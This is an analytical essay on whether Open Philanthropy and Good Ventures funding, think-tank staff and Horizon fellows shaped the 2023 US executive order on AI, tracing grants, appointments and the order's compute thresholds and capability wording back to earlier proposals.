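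Open Philanthropy made the original grant because it wanted policymakers to have good advice on AI, and it thought national security officials cared too much about technological superiority and too little about accidents. But it also worried that regulation "could be premature and might be harmful at this time", and that CSET might attract regulators' attention too soon. It was reassured by its belief that CSET shared this caution. This is good evidence that Open Philanthropy did not launch CSET to get the rules of 2023. CSET's work could still have influenced those rules, since advice funded in 2019 may be useful for purposes the donor did not have in mind.

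The RAND gifts were for Jason Matheny, RAND's president, to spend at his discretion, although the tax return's label, "general support", suggests they were for RAND as a whole. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, Matheny put the April gift into a technology policy training programme and a research fund. He divided the $10.5 million among similar projects, RAND's graduate school and a centre for China studies. His uses of the April gift were broader than the research on "potential risks from advanced AI" that Politico described. That phrase is the name of the grant programme under which Open Philanthropy filed the gift.

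A gift of this sort depends on the donor's confidence in a person. Matheny was CSET's founding director, and Open Philanthropy wrote in 2019 that it would have to reconsider its support for CSET if he left. He went to the White House in 2021, but Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $38.92 million that August and went on to support him at RAND. The choice of Matheny suggests what sort of work Open Philanthropy hoped for, but it does not show that anyone there chose RAND's projects or saw its advice to the government.

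Earmarked grants give donors the most control over the subject, and they are the easiest to trace because the record names the work. Many are small. Longterm Wiki lists $25,000 to the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at Berkeley in July 2021 for work on AI standards, and about $154,800 to Rethink Priorities in April 2023 for research on AI governance, with a focus on security features in hardware. Politico mentions a 2020 grant to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, earmarked for the researcher Paul Scharre, who later advocated licensing advanced AI. If a government text repeats an idea from one of these projects, a $25,000 grant could be better evidence of influence than $55 million in general support. Even then, the donor may have chosen only the topic and not the conclusion.

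Private foundations have a tax reason to avoid earmarking grants, because they face a penalty tax on money they direct to lobbying, whereas a charity can use general support for some lobbying. Good Ventures Foundation answered "No" to the tax form's question about whether it had tried to influence legislation. That answer has limited relevance to the US order, since an executive order is not legislation.

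### How grants build a field

Donors can also influence policy by helping to form a community of experts, without asking any of them for a particular proposal. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues made this case in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), arguing that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one "AI safety epistemic community" whose recruitment and research reinforce each other. They examined how this happens in web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions.

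In the single year covered by its tax return, Good Ventures Foundation gave $1.2 million for 80,000 Hours, a career advice service, and $500,000 for Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong. It gave $4.25 million to the forecasting platform Metaculus and about $2.8 million to the Forecasting Research Institute. It also funded research at specialist groups and many universities, and gave $49,500 for a prize for finding tasks on which larger language models do worse. Most academic fields have career advice and prizes, but it is less usual for one foundation to fund so many parts of a field at once.

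These payments make it plausible that the donors affected who was available to advise governments in 2023. But people already worried about AI were the most likely to apply for the money, and they might have gone into policy work without it. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment written for prospective donors, reports that every fellow interviewed thought Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, and that everyone who had completed the fellowship had stayed in policy work. However, this was a small sample of several current and former fellows, and Founders Pledge did not compare them with similar people who had missed out on a place.

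### The dispute over dissent in think tanks

Brendan Bordelon, who reported on the donors for Politico, thought that so much money also discouraged disagreement. In *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023), he said that Open Philanthropy funds many think tanks with few conditions beyond the subject, which makes its money hard to refuse. As a result, he said, policy experts who doubted the emphasis on existential risk were reluctant to say so on the record, which created an "echo chamber".

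The tax return supports the point about breadth. Besides CSET, RAND and the Center for a New American Security, it lists fellowship payments to Brookings ($92,000), the Center for Strategic and International Studies ($45,000), the Center for Democracy and Technology ($27,472), the Carnegie Endowment ($25,907) and the Nuclear Threat Initiative ($9,750). A payment of $9,750 is unlikely to make anyone keep quiet, though the hope of a larger grant the next year might.

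It is hard to establish whether people did keep quiet, because silence leaves little evidence. The two AI researchers who criticised the network most prominently in Politico, Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, were at universities, which fits Bordelon's account. Yet Raji's university, Berkeley, received $2.1 million from Good Ventures that year for its Center for Human-Compatible AI, though a large university depends less on any one donor than a think tank does. At RAND, some employees objected to the institute's AI work in a meeting, and their dissent became public through a leaked recording that Bordelon obtained. That also fits his claim, but employees of most organisations prefer to criticise their management in private.

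The grantees told Politico that funders do not steer their findings. RAND's spokesperson said strict guidelines prevent any funder from influencing its analysis, and CSET's spokesperson said it has complete discretion over its projects and recommendations. The Center for a New American Security said it takes no institutional positions. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said many of its AI policy grantees don't particularly share its concerns about catastrophe.

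These replies, like Zwetsloot's defence of Horizon, answer the charge that donors give orders better than they answer Bordelon's complaint. An August 2022 document is more relevant to that complaint. In it, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who "share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but also that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not require any particular worldview. So, at least at the start, the donor's interests partly shaped its description of suitable candidates. Finding out whether opinion narrowed would require comparing what think tanks published before and after their first grants with the output of similar think tanks that received none.

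### What grant records leave out

Public records omit some gifts and make others hard to identify. When Politico asked in October 2023 how much Open Philanthropy had spent on Horizon fellows since the first $3 million, Levine declined to say and called the number "in flux". Good Ventures' tax return later showed that it had paid Horizon almost $12 million in general support by the time Politico asked.

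Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $6.45 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2022, with "Education" as the only stated purpose. Community foundations manage accounts for other donors, so the filing does not identify the original donor. Grantable also lists $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, a separate body whose grants would not appear in a Good Ventures return.

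When a recipient passes grant money on, the funder's tax return can fail to show who finally received it. In the year to June 2023, Good Ventures paid $769,680 through Effective Ventures, a charity that hosted several effective altruism projects, for "collaborative AI policy work" by the grantmaking adviser Longview Philanthropy. It paid another $5.87 million through Effective Ventures for two funds that make their own grants, whose recipients the return does not name. Sometimes an intermediary only holds the money for a named project. Rethink Priorities, for example, received $1.96 million for Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI, so a search for Epoch as the recipient would miss that payment.

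Grant records also exclude investments, so they do not show Moskovitz's financial interest in the AI industry. He took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and told Politico that any returns would go to his philanthropic work.

The lists can also make a donor look more dominant than it was. Good Ventures accounts for nearly four-fifths of the $50 million in grants to RAND that Grantable found for 2020 to 2024. But RAND does much of its research under government contracts, which these filings do not cover. Officials who might have listened to RAND's donor-funded researchers were already paying other people at RAND for advice.

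## Career records: from funded organisations into the US government

Jason Matheny, Ben Buchanan and Jeff Alstott all held technology posts in the Biden White House, and all have worked for think tanks that Open Philanthropy funded. Matheny and Buchanan came from CSET, and Alstott went to RAND afterwards. We can check the dates of their posts to see who was still in government in 2023, when officials were writing the US order.

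### Matheny and Alstott

Matheny was a senior official before CSET existed. He headed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which develops technology for the US intelligence agencies, from 2015 to 2018, according to Nextgov's *Biden’s Latest Tech Appointments* (2021). CSET announced his move to the White House on 8 March 2021. CSET's *Former IARPA Head Lands Three New White House Tech Roles* lists his three titles there, which together made him a leading adviser on technology at both the National Security Council (NSC) and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). He left in June 2022, after RAND (2022) had announced that he would become its president on 5 July.

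Matheny left the White House before ChatGPT was released and about 16 months before Biden signed the order, so he can't have drafted it as an official. If he affected the order, he did so through people he had hired or through RAND's advice to the government.

Matheny's career also illustrates the selection problem. He had already run an intelligence research agency when Open Philanthropy backed a think tank under his leadership, so Open Philanthropy did not get him into government. His standing in Washington may have been one reason for the funding.

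Alstott had also worked in government before RAND received any of its 2023 grants. Aspen Security Forum's *Jeff Alstott* describes him as a member of the intelligence community who had managed IARPA research on AI, biosecurity and forecasting. SCAI's *Jeff Alstott* (2025), a short biography, lists two White House posts, as a director at the NSC and an assistant director at OSTP. He worked alongside Matheny at the White House and had moved to RAND by April 2023, so RAND's grants that year cannot explain those posts.

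Alstott's contact with Congress is the best-documented part of what he did next. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that he emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by the founder of eBay. He wrote that he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He stressed that it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson said he asked this because the plan was unfinished.

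In September 2023 Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee about existential risks from AI. Senator Mitt Romney said testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Alstott had access to legislators and could alarm at least one of them, but Congress did not write the order, which did not adopt licensing.

### Buchanan's appointment

Buchanan matters more here because he was in the White House throughout 2023. According to CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), an interview transcript, he was at Harvard's Belfer Center before becoming a professor at Georgetown and a senior fellow at CSET. It gives his first White House post as the NSC's director for technology and national security. He became Biden's special adviser on AI in June 2023, according to Washington AI Network (2024), and worked in the chief of staff's office. The staff list that OSTP (2023)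 issued four weeks before the order also lists him as an assistant director for cybersecurity and AI.

In April 2026 the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reported on records of Buchanan's appointment, obtained through a freedom of information request. Matheny had hired Buchanan for a temporary post under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act and asked him to help with the administration's AI policies. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it each month.

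Taxpayers paid for Buchanan's work at the White House. Open Philanthropy had funded CSET, where he previously worked, but it did not pay for his government post. The source of the money is easy to mistake because the outside organisation pays in many IPA arrangements, and whoever pays, the paperwork starts with someone on a university or nonprofit payroll.

The grants to CSET could still have affected who got the job. Matheny had run the think tank where Buchanan directed a project on cybersecurity and AI, so he was hiring someone whose work he knew. Another former senior fellow, Tarun Chhabra, became the NSC's senior director for technology and national security, according to CSET. It is probably not a coincidence that three people from one young think tank worked in the same part of the White House staff. But a think tank on security and technology recruits from the same small pool of experts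 as the White House, and the administration might have found all three without CSET. Buchanan was promoted in June 2023, a year after Matheny left, so other people must have valued him by then.

The Examiner also linked Buchanan to Moskovitz through Anthropic. Buchanan had helped design limits on exports of advanced chips to China. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep export controls. This is very weak evidence that Moskovitz influenced Buchanan. The controls came before ChatGPT, and many national security specialists with no stake in Anthropic wanted them. The Examiner acknowledged that ties to CSET did not mean its donors were dictating anyone's views.

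Buchanan told the Examiner that he had spent his whole career trying to ensure that the United States, not China, leads in AI and that the technology is safe. He said he had taken leave from his professorship, had carefully followed the law and the ethics rules, and had reported only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that the act exists to let the government borrow academics with technical knowledge, and that both Biden and Trump had used it to hire AI experts.

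Buchanan's reply and the reimbursements are a good answer to the suggestion that he was working for a donor, but an official can be entirely loyal to the president and still rely on ideas from an earlier job. Buchanan's career shows that he had access to the drafting and had spent time among people who took AI's dangers seriously, but not whether he would have acted differently if Open Philanthropy had never funded CSET. At Harvard in about 2016, he was already writing a guide to machine learning for policymakers, which suggests that his interest in the subject did not come from CSET. Finding out whether CSET changed his opinions would require comparing his recommendations from before and after he joined.

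### Other people who worked on the order

Anyone who searches the White House staff for alumni of funded organisations will find some. Pirate Wires reviewed the later careers of 35 former Biden staff who had dealt with AI policy, so the three former CSET people were a small part of a large group, even if they held important posts. Buchanan called Elizabeth Kelly, another White House official, "a key partner in the executive order". She later led the US AI Safety Institute.

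Lav Varshney, an electrical engineer at the University of Illinois, spent a year at the NSC from 31 August 2022, working under Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology. In an interview after his return to the university (Laws 2024, *A Year as a White House Fellow*), he said that he contributed to the order and that the work on it covered how to characterise the performance of large AI models "in terms of resources", which he considered an open research question. This work bears directly on the order's rules for large models, because a compute threshold characterises models by the resources they use.

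Varshney joined the White House through the White House Fellowship, a government programme that President Lyndon Johnson founded in 1964. He learned of it from an announcement on a National Academy of Engineering email list, so he did not enter through the funded network. He could still have used the network's research once he was there, but his example shows that the administration had other sources of technical expertise on this question.

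### The Horizon fellowship

Unlike Buchanan, Horizon's fellows are paid by the nonprofit while they work in government. Horizon selects applicants with expertise in AI, biotechnology or a related field. *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advertised its third cohort, though Horizon has also advertised on general job boards. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that it looks for people willing to live on public-sector pay in the long run.

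Fellows then take about ten weeks of part-time, mostly online training in how policymaking works and how to write for policymakers. After the training, fellows and possible host offices interview each other to find a match. Horizon introduces them, and most fellows can choose among several offers, according to Opportunity Desk (2025). A placement lasts one or two years, and a fellow can spend the first year at a think tank and the second in government. In 2023 most fellows earned a base salary of $105,000, while junior fellows, mostly recent graduates, earned $70,000. The host organisation supervises and directs the fellow's work, according to Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*.

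Open Philanthropy listed where the 15 fellows in the first cohort, which started in 2022, were placed. Ten went to think tanks, three to executive agencies and two to Congress. A second cohort of 20 had joined the programme by October 2023. Most of the fellows Politico could identify in government at that time were in Congress. Politico named six congressional offices and asked them what the fellows did.

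| Congressional office | Fellow's field | What the office told Politico |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Martin Heinrich | AI | The fellow always worked under senior aides and legislative staff, and the senator decided policy |
| Senator Mike Rounds | AI | No reply |
| Senator Todd Young | Biosecurity | The fellow had "limited involvement in AI policymaking" and worked mainly on a biotechnology commission |
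| Senator Richard Blumenthal | AI | The office would not say whether the fellow was helping with the senator's licensing plan |
| House Science Committee | AI | The fellow worked under policy staff on the committee's priorities, including innovation and competitiveness |
| Senate Commerce Committee | AI | The fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, and the committee had since hired the fellow full-time |

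These answers make the fellows sound like junior staff, but offices facing awkward questions have an incentive to play down the fellows' role. Open Philanthropy wrote on a web page that fellows would be involved in "drafting legislation" and in educating members of Congress. Photographs also show the fellows from Heinrich's and Rounds's offices at a closed Senate forum on AI that September. It seems likely that some fellows had a real part in congressional work on AI, but we can infer little from this about the US order.

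The fellows in executive departments are more relevant because, as Varshney described, departments and agencies across the government helped to put the order together. A fellow in one of them might have commented on a draft. But only one of the three executive branch fellows in the first cohort was working on AI, at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The other two specialised in biosecurity. As an example of what the fellowship had achieved, Zwetsloot cited a fellow at the Department of Health and Human Services who helped run the department's free Covid test and mask programme.

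OSTP's staff list for October 2023 includes fellows from several other programmes, but nobody with the title of Horizon fellow. This is only weak evidence that no Horizon fellow worked on the order, because OSTP was one of several offices that worked on it and titles do not always reveal such arrangements. Buchanan's entry on the same list, for example, does not show that he came in through an IPA appointment.

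The fellows' biographies are also a partial check on Zwetsloot's claim that Horizon looks for a variety of perspectives. At least three of the first 15 had worked at research groups concerned with extreme or long-term risks, such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to Open Philanthropy. But Krystal Jackson had been an organiser with Data for Black Lives, one of the groups that later held a briefing in Congress to draw attention to AI's effects on civil rights. Michael Yang had worked on algorithmic fairness and joined a project on equity at the Center for Democracy and Technology. The first fellows clearly did not all come from the same background, though three of 15 is a large share for such a small field.

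### The conflict-of-interest dispute

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a specific policy interest. He said they also should not draft legislation or brief lawmakers on subjects where their backers might gain, and he thought Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic created this problem.

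David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought that paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask their links to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or the AI companies. He compared the arrangement to the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC using a seemingly independent foundation to pay for foreign policy experts in Congress.

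Zwetsloot replied that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular congressional offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said his organisation had played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows, even while it was paying for the first cohort directly. He called it "misguided" to think that money motivated the donors or grantees. He argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and so help their smaller competitors. Critics of licensing disputed this.

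Levine's answer deals with financial interests, but Stretton's principle also covers policy interests, and Open Philanthropy openly wanted governments to take catastrophic risks seriously. A strict version of Stretton's rule would prevent many other organisations from sponsoring fellows in the subjects they know best. Skaggs's demand for disclosure is easier to meet. The first cohort partly met it, because the programme was then called the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship. A visitor to a Senate office can learn much less about who is paying from the name Horizon, although the grants and many of the fellows' biographies were online.

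In July 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, extended the complaint to the agencies carrying out the US order. He wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Departments of Commerce and Transportation, according to the committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*. The order had required more than 100 actions. Agencies had finished every task due within 180 days but had hired only 150 people into AI roles, so Cruz wanted to know who had done the work. His letter to the science foundation (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) suggested that it might have been staff on IPA appointments whose salaries outside organisations paid. He asked for their names, duties and written agreements.

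Cruz was right that agencies do not have to report IPA assignments to the government's central personnel office, which makes it hard for outsiders to count them. But his conclusion that large AI companies were influencing policy "from the inside" went well beyond his evidence. One of his main sources was a March 2024 newspaper report that Moskovitz was paying for fellows in AI roles at the NSC and the Departments of Defense and Commerce. Moskovitz is an investor and donor, not an AI company. If those fellows arrived after October 2023, they could have helped carry out the order but not write it. Cruz also said that IPA staff cost the agencies nothing, which was not true of Buchanan.

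That September Cruz also wrote to Matheny, asking him to explain RAND's role in drafting the order and to identify everyone at RAND who had worked with or for the federal government, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024). Horizon later repeated its defence to the Washington Examiner. By then it had placed fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices, and some of its fellows had published criticism of apocalyptic arguments about AI, according to the newspaper's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. A donor that wanted obedient staff would presumably have avoided such critics. The spread across parties is weaker evidence of independence, since members of both parties can share a worry about catastrophic AI risk.

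### Schmidt Futures and ordinary practice

Sponsoring people to work in government was common well before Horizon. Levine and Zwetsloot both pointed to TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science. TechCongress expected to place 24 technologists in Congress in 2023 (*Announcing our June 2023 Fellows' Placements*, 2023), more than Horizon's entire second cohort. The association had two fellows on OSTP's staff list that October. Stanford University sponsored a student who helped draft AI policy at the White House budget office (Stanford HAI, *AI Ethics and Public Service*). The National Science Foundation, one of the agencies that Cruz questioned, had asked for money to help support 1,630 IPA positions.

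The closest parallel to Open Philanthropy is Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic organisation of Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. He too was a billionaire with strong views on AI and investments in the industry. More than a dozen OSTP employees had been associates of his, and Schmidt Futures had indirectly paid the salaries of two, according to *Ex-Google CEO helped shape Biden's Science and Technology Office* (Becker's Hospital Review), which summarises a Politico investigation from March 2022. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) identifies one of them as Marc Aidinoff, who later became the office's chief of staff. OSTP's lawyers urged another employee to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt Futures funded.

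Some later coverage overstated Schmidt's importance. In December 2022 Politico reported that he was helping to pay more than two dozen Biden officials through the Federation of American Scientists. *Politico article from Thursday December 22, 2022*, a forum post about the story, pointed out that Schmidt Futures supplied less than 30% of the fund that paid them. The Republican senator Chuck Grassley still wrote to OSTP the next month to question the arrangement (Grassley, 2023). His concerns were much the same as Cruz's, so the objection to privately paid officials was not first raised about effective altruism.

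The comparison with Schmidt makes Horizon look less unusual, but it doesn't show that the practice is harmless. OSTP's general counsel at the time saw serious ethical problems in the office's attempts to have Schmidt's foundation pay OSTP staff. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, told Politico that Open Philanthropy was following "the same playbook" as Schmidt.

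That blueprint is some evidence against a simple link between salaries and policy. Published by OSTP in 2022, it called for protections against harms such as algorithmic discrimination. Schmidt mainly wanted more American investment in AI and faster progress against China, and a think tank he funded had dismissed protective AI regulation as "FOMO" and "virtue signaling", Winters noted. OSTP, the office where he had the most associates, thus published a document that conflicted with that position, although the staff whose pay he supported may have worked on other subjects.

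## Comparing texts: the US executive order and earlier proposals

In a September 2024 letter to Matheny, Ted Cruz claimed that the US order "captures all six" of the recommendations that Alstott, a RAND official, had made to Congress (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Alstott testified on 19 September 2023, 41 days before Biden signed the order. Cruz's only support for the claim was a footnote in which he told readers to compare the testimony with the order. That comparison is useful because careers show only that people from funded organisations had access to the White House, not which of their ideas the order contains.

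### Alstott's six recommendations

Most of the order's clauses on powerful models are in section 4, on safety and security. The table lists them beside the recommendations in Alstott's *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023), which are divided into nine parts because some contain several requests.

| What Alstott recommended | What the order did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of large computing clusters, such as those with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips, must report them | Anyone who acquires, develops or possesses a cluster above 10^20 operations a second must report its location and computing power | Adopted, with a higher cutoff |
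| These clusters must have adequate cybersecurity | No such duty | Absent |
| Clusters must check the identity of anyone running a computation large enough to train a powerful model | The Commerce Department must propose rules making cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models, and making foreign resellers verify foreign customers' identities | Weakened |
| Developers of models above 10^26 operations must protect them from theft and leaks | Developers must tell the government what protection they have | Weakened |
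| Independent assessors must examine these models before and during training and again before release | Developers must report the results of safety tests | Weakened |
| The government could hold back a model that is not safe enough | No such power | Absent |
| Companies and agencies get a safe harbour, where they can share safety problems without fear of penalties | No safe harbour in the sections on powerful models | Absent |
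| Suppliers of gene synthesis services and machines must check their customers | A federal framework encourages suppliers to screen customers, and federally funded life scientists must buy from suppliers that follow it | Weakened |
| Suppliers must screen genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs, for signs of a pathogen | The same framework covers the screening of sequences, but sets no length | Weakened |

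The order adopted one of the nine parts, weakened five and left out three. Cruz could fairly have said that the order covered the subjects of five of the six recommendations. But it included no safe harbour, and it gave nobody the power to hold back an unsafe model, which was the most demanding item on the list.

Even the adopted part has different numbers, so whoever wrote this clause did not simply copy Alstott. A cluster needed about 100,000 top chips of 2023 to reach the order's cutoff, ten times the number in Alstott's example. A cluster of that size could perform 10^26 operations, the order's threshold for models, in under twelve days. With 10,000 chips, a developer could still train a model above that threshold in about four months without owning a cluster that it had to report. The order also counts only machines in a single data centre with network connections faster than 100 gigabits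 a second, a detail missing from the testimony.

The order required companies to report on how they protected their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but did not require them to secure the weights. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) says at one point that it did, though the paper's summary correctly describes a duty to report. The duty on testing was also light at first. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes voluntary standards, was to produce guidance on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get dangerous behaviour out of a model. Until it did, developers had to describe only the tests they had chosen to run. Alstott had wanted something like the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. The closest provision in the order instructed the Department of Energy to build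 tools for evaluating whether models could help with nuclear, biological or chemical threats, but it did not require companies to submit their models.

The proposals may have been weakened because of legal limits rather than because officials disliked them. Alstott was speaking to Congress, which can create new legal duties, whereas a president has to base them on existing law. The Biden administration relied on the Defense Production Act for the reporting duties and on emergency powers against foreign cyberattacks for the cloud rules. Those emergency powers probably explain why the customer checks cover only foreigners. On gene synthesis, the order used federal research money to put pressure on suppliers, so a buyer without federal funding could still use a supplier that did no screening.

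In the same letter, Cruz also called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, though its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. He wrote that the order let officials monitor every company even considering developing an AI model, although the interim thresholds excluded nearly all of them. He had a better point about Matheny's other roles. Anthropic had named Matheny as one of five members of the trust that oversees the company, and he sat on Horizon's board. These ties are a good reason to look closely at RAND's advice, but they are not evidence that the order followed it.

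### Other sources for the same clauses

These ideas probably did not reach the order through the testimony. Officials had probably done much of their work by 19 September, and Alstott may have been repeating in public what RAND had already told them in private. He had also worked at the White House, so he may have known what his former colleagues were planning. The testimony is more useful as a dated record of what a senior RAND researcher wanted.

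Some of the ideas came from the government. On 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which ordered identity checks on foreign cloud customers. Biden's order cites it and extends it to the training of large AI models. *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence" Request for Information* (Fist, Depp and Withers, 2023), a submission from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), part of the funded network, proposed what it called a less ambitious version of Trump's rule. It would apply only to customers using very large amounts of computing power, far less than 1% of cloud users.

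Screening of synthetic gene purchases also predated the executive order. Biosecurity experts were already advocating it, and the order directed OSTP to build on existing government guidance. The screening clauses are therefore weak evidence of RAND's influence, though RAND may have helped to get them into an order about AI.

The order's main requirement for AI developers was that they tell the government about any current or planned training of a dual-use foundation model, and about who owned the weights. Alstott did not recommend this. He said that oversight would need visibility into the whole life of a model, but the reports he asked for were about computing clusters. *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence (Response to the OSTP Request for Information)*, by Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues at the research group GovAI, is a much closer match. It proposed requiring developers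 to report training runs above a certain threshold.

GovAI and CNAS were both answering a public request from OSTP with a deadline of 7 July 2023, according to the law firm Mintz (2023). The White House had therefore asked for these proposals and could read them well before it finished the order. They pass a hoop test that many think-tank reports would fail, because there is usually no evidence that a report reached the right office. Passing this test does not show that anyone in the White House used the proposals.

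The CNAS submission also makes it hard to credit RAND in particular. Fist and colleagues asked the government to track data centres capable of training frontier models, set minimum cybersecurity standards for them and require checks on customers who use large amounts of computing power. Alstott's first recommendation, made two months later, had the same three parts. Good Ventures had given money to both think tanks in the year to June 2023, so which of them officials listened to may not matter for the question of donor influence. But the agreement between RAND, CNAS and GovAI should not count as three separate pieces of evidence, because people in this small field read one another's work and wrote together. Markus Anderljung, for example, was affiliated with both GovAI and CNAS.

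### The history of 10^26

The order's threshold of 10^26 operations seems specific enough to trace. Alstott suggested it in September 2023 as a possible starting point for his security rules, and described it as several times the computation used for any earlier AI system. It had already appeared in Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues' *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper by 24 authors on how governments could regulate the most capable models. A revised version came out eight days after Biden signed the order, but the version of 6 July already contains the number twice, in a footnote as an amount of computation that perhaps no model had yet used, and in an appendix as an example of a possible threshold.

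Anderljung and colleagues did not recommend 10^26. They wrote that they had no definite recommendation and that their definition of frontier AI was not precise enough for regulation. They liked a compute threshold because it is simple and objective, and because companies that can afford so much computation can usually afford to comply with rules. They suggested that the threshold could fall over time to allow for better algorithms. The order dealt with this by telling the Commerce Department to set its own technical conditions and update them regularly. The 10^26 threshold would apply until the department set those conditions.

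The number was not yet standard among funded researchers in the summer of 2023. The summary of GovAI's submission refers to a threshold without giving a figure. Fist and colleagues suggested about 10^27 bit operations. This measure, taken from the government's export controls, multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in the numbers involved. AI training commonly used 16-bit numbers, so their figure equals about 6 × 10^25 ordinary operations, a little below the order's threshold. Fist also co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* with 23 others, so he put his name to two slightly different figures in the same month.

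Alstott's licensing plan was already circulating in April 2023, three months before the paper came out. A draft of the paper had also been discussed at a workshop before publication. Because so much discussion took place in private before July, the published documents can't show who thought of 10^26 first, or whether Alstott took it from the paper.

All these proposals aimed to single out the next generation of models. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation used for training was growing about fourfold each year, so the threshold had to be a few times the computation used to train the largest existing model. Anyone who wanted a round power of ten in that range would have chosen 10^26. If officials who followed the funded proposals would have written 10^26 nine times out of ten, and officials who worked out a similar threshold themselves would have done so seven times out of ten, then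 the match is only about 1.3 times as likely if the proposals influenced the order. It would raise a 50% probability of influence to 56%. These figures are guesses, but it is hard to find plausible ones that would make the match strong evidence.

The decision to use training computation at all is more revealing. Even in 2024, Heim and Koessler could cite only four works that treated computation as a way to govern AI and suggested thresholds for training. Two were from 2023: *Frontier AI Regulation* and one that Heim, who worked at GovAI, had co-written. Officials looking for published arguments for such a threshold in 2023 would probably have read work by people at GovAI or their co-authors.

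That list would not include unpublished work, however, and the government had its own expertise. The Commerce Department's export controls on chips already counted operations, though not the total used to train a model. Varshney, an engineer who spent a year at the National Security Council, recalled work there on how to characterise large models by the resources they use. Either could have led officials to a compute threshold without the funded network's help, though the GovAI proposals are closer to the order's rule.

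The order also sets a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Alstott did not propose this threshold, despite his interest in biological weapons, and Anderljung and colleagues left such specialised models out of their definition because they thought more targeted regulation might suit those models better. The drafters must have got the figure from someone else or worked it out themselves, and they could have arrived at the threshold for general models in the same way.

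### A list of dangerous capabilities

The strongest textual evidence is a list of dangerous capabilities, which has received much less attention than the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues gave four examples of capabilities that would make a model dangerous enough to regulate. The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model includes three examples, which closely resemble three of those four.

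| Subject | *Frontier AI Regulation*, July 2023 | US order, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "Allowing a non-expert to design and synthesize" biological or chemical weapons | Making it much easier "for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire, or use" such weapons, or radiological or nuclear ones |
| Disinformation | Highly persuasive, personalised disinformation | Not included |
| Cyberattacks | "unprecedented offensive cyber capabilities" | "powerful offensive cyber operations" |
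| Loss of control | "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" | "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" |

The order lists the same subjects as the paper in the same sequence, and the wording of the last item is nearly identical. The shared subjects alone would prove little, since weapons and cyberattacks are obvious concerns for a government. But "through means of deception and obfuscation" is a clumsy phrase, and someone drafting from scratch would more naturally write "by deceiving people". Both the order's definition and the paper's footnote on cyberattacks also mention automating the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities.

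Suppose an official working from the paper had a one in five chance of keeping the phrase about deception, and an official who had never seen the paper had a one in 200 chance of inventing it. The match would then be 40 times as likely if the official had used the paper, which would raise the probability that the official used it from 50% to about 98%. The phrase would still be good evidence if these estimates were several times too generous, unlike the match on 10^26.

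The match could come from a shared source, as another similarity in the same definition did. The order describes a dual-use foundation model as one trained on broad data that generally uses self-supervision, meaning that it learns from raw data without human labels. Anderljung and colleagues use almost the same words, but they were quoting a 2021 report by Rishi Bommasani and others that had popularised the term "foundation model". The order's drafters could have used that report directly, so this overlap is no evidence that they used the paper. Anderljung and colleagues present the phrase about deception, however, as their own wording. They cite several works on the risk, and one of these might contain the phrase, but until someone finds it there, the paper is the best candidate for its source.

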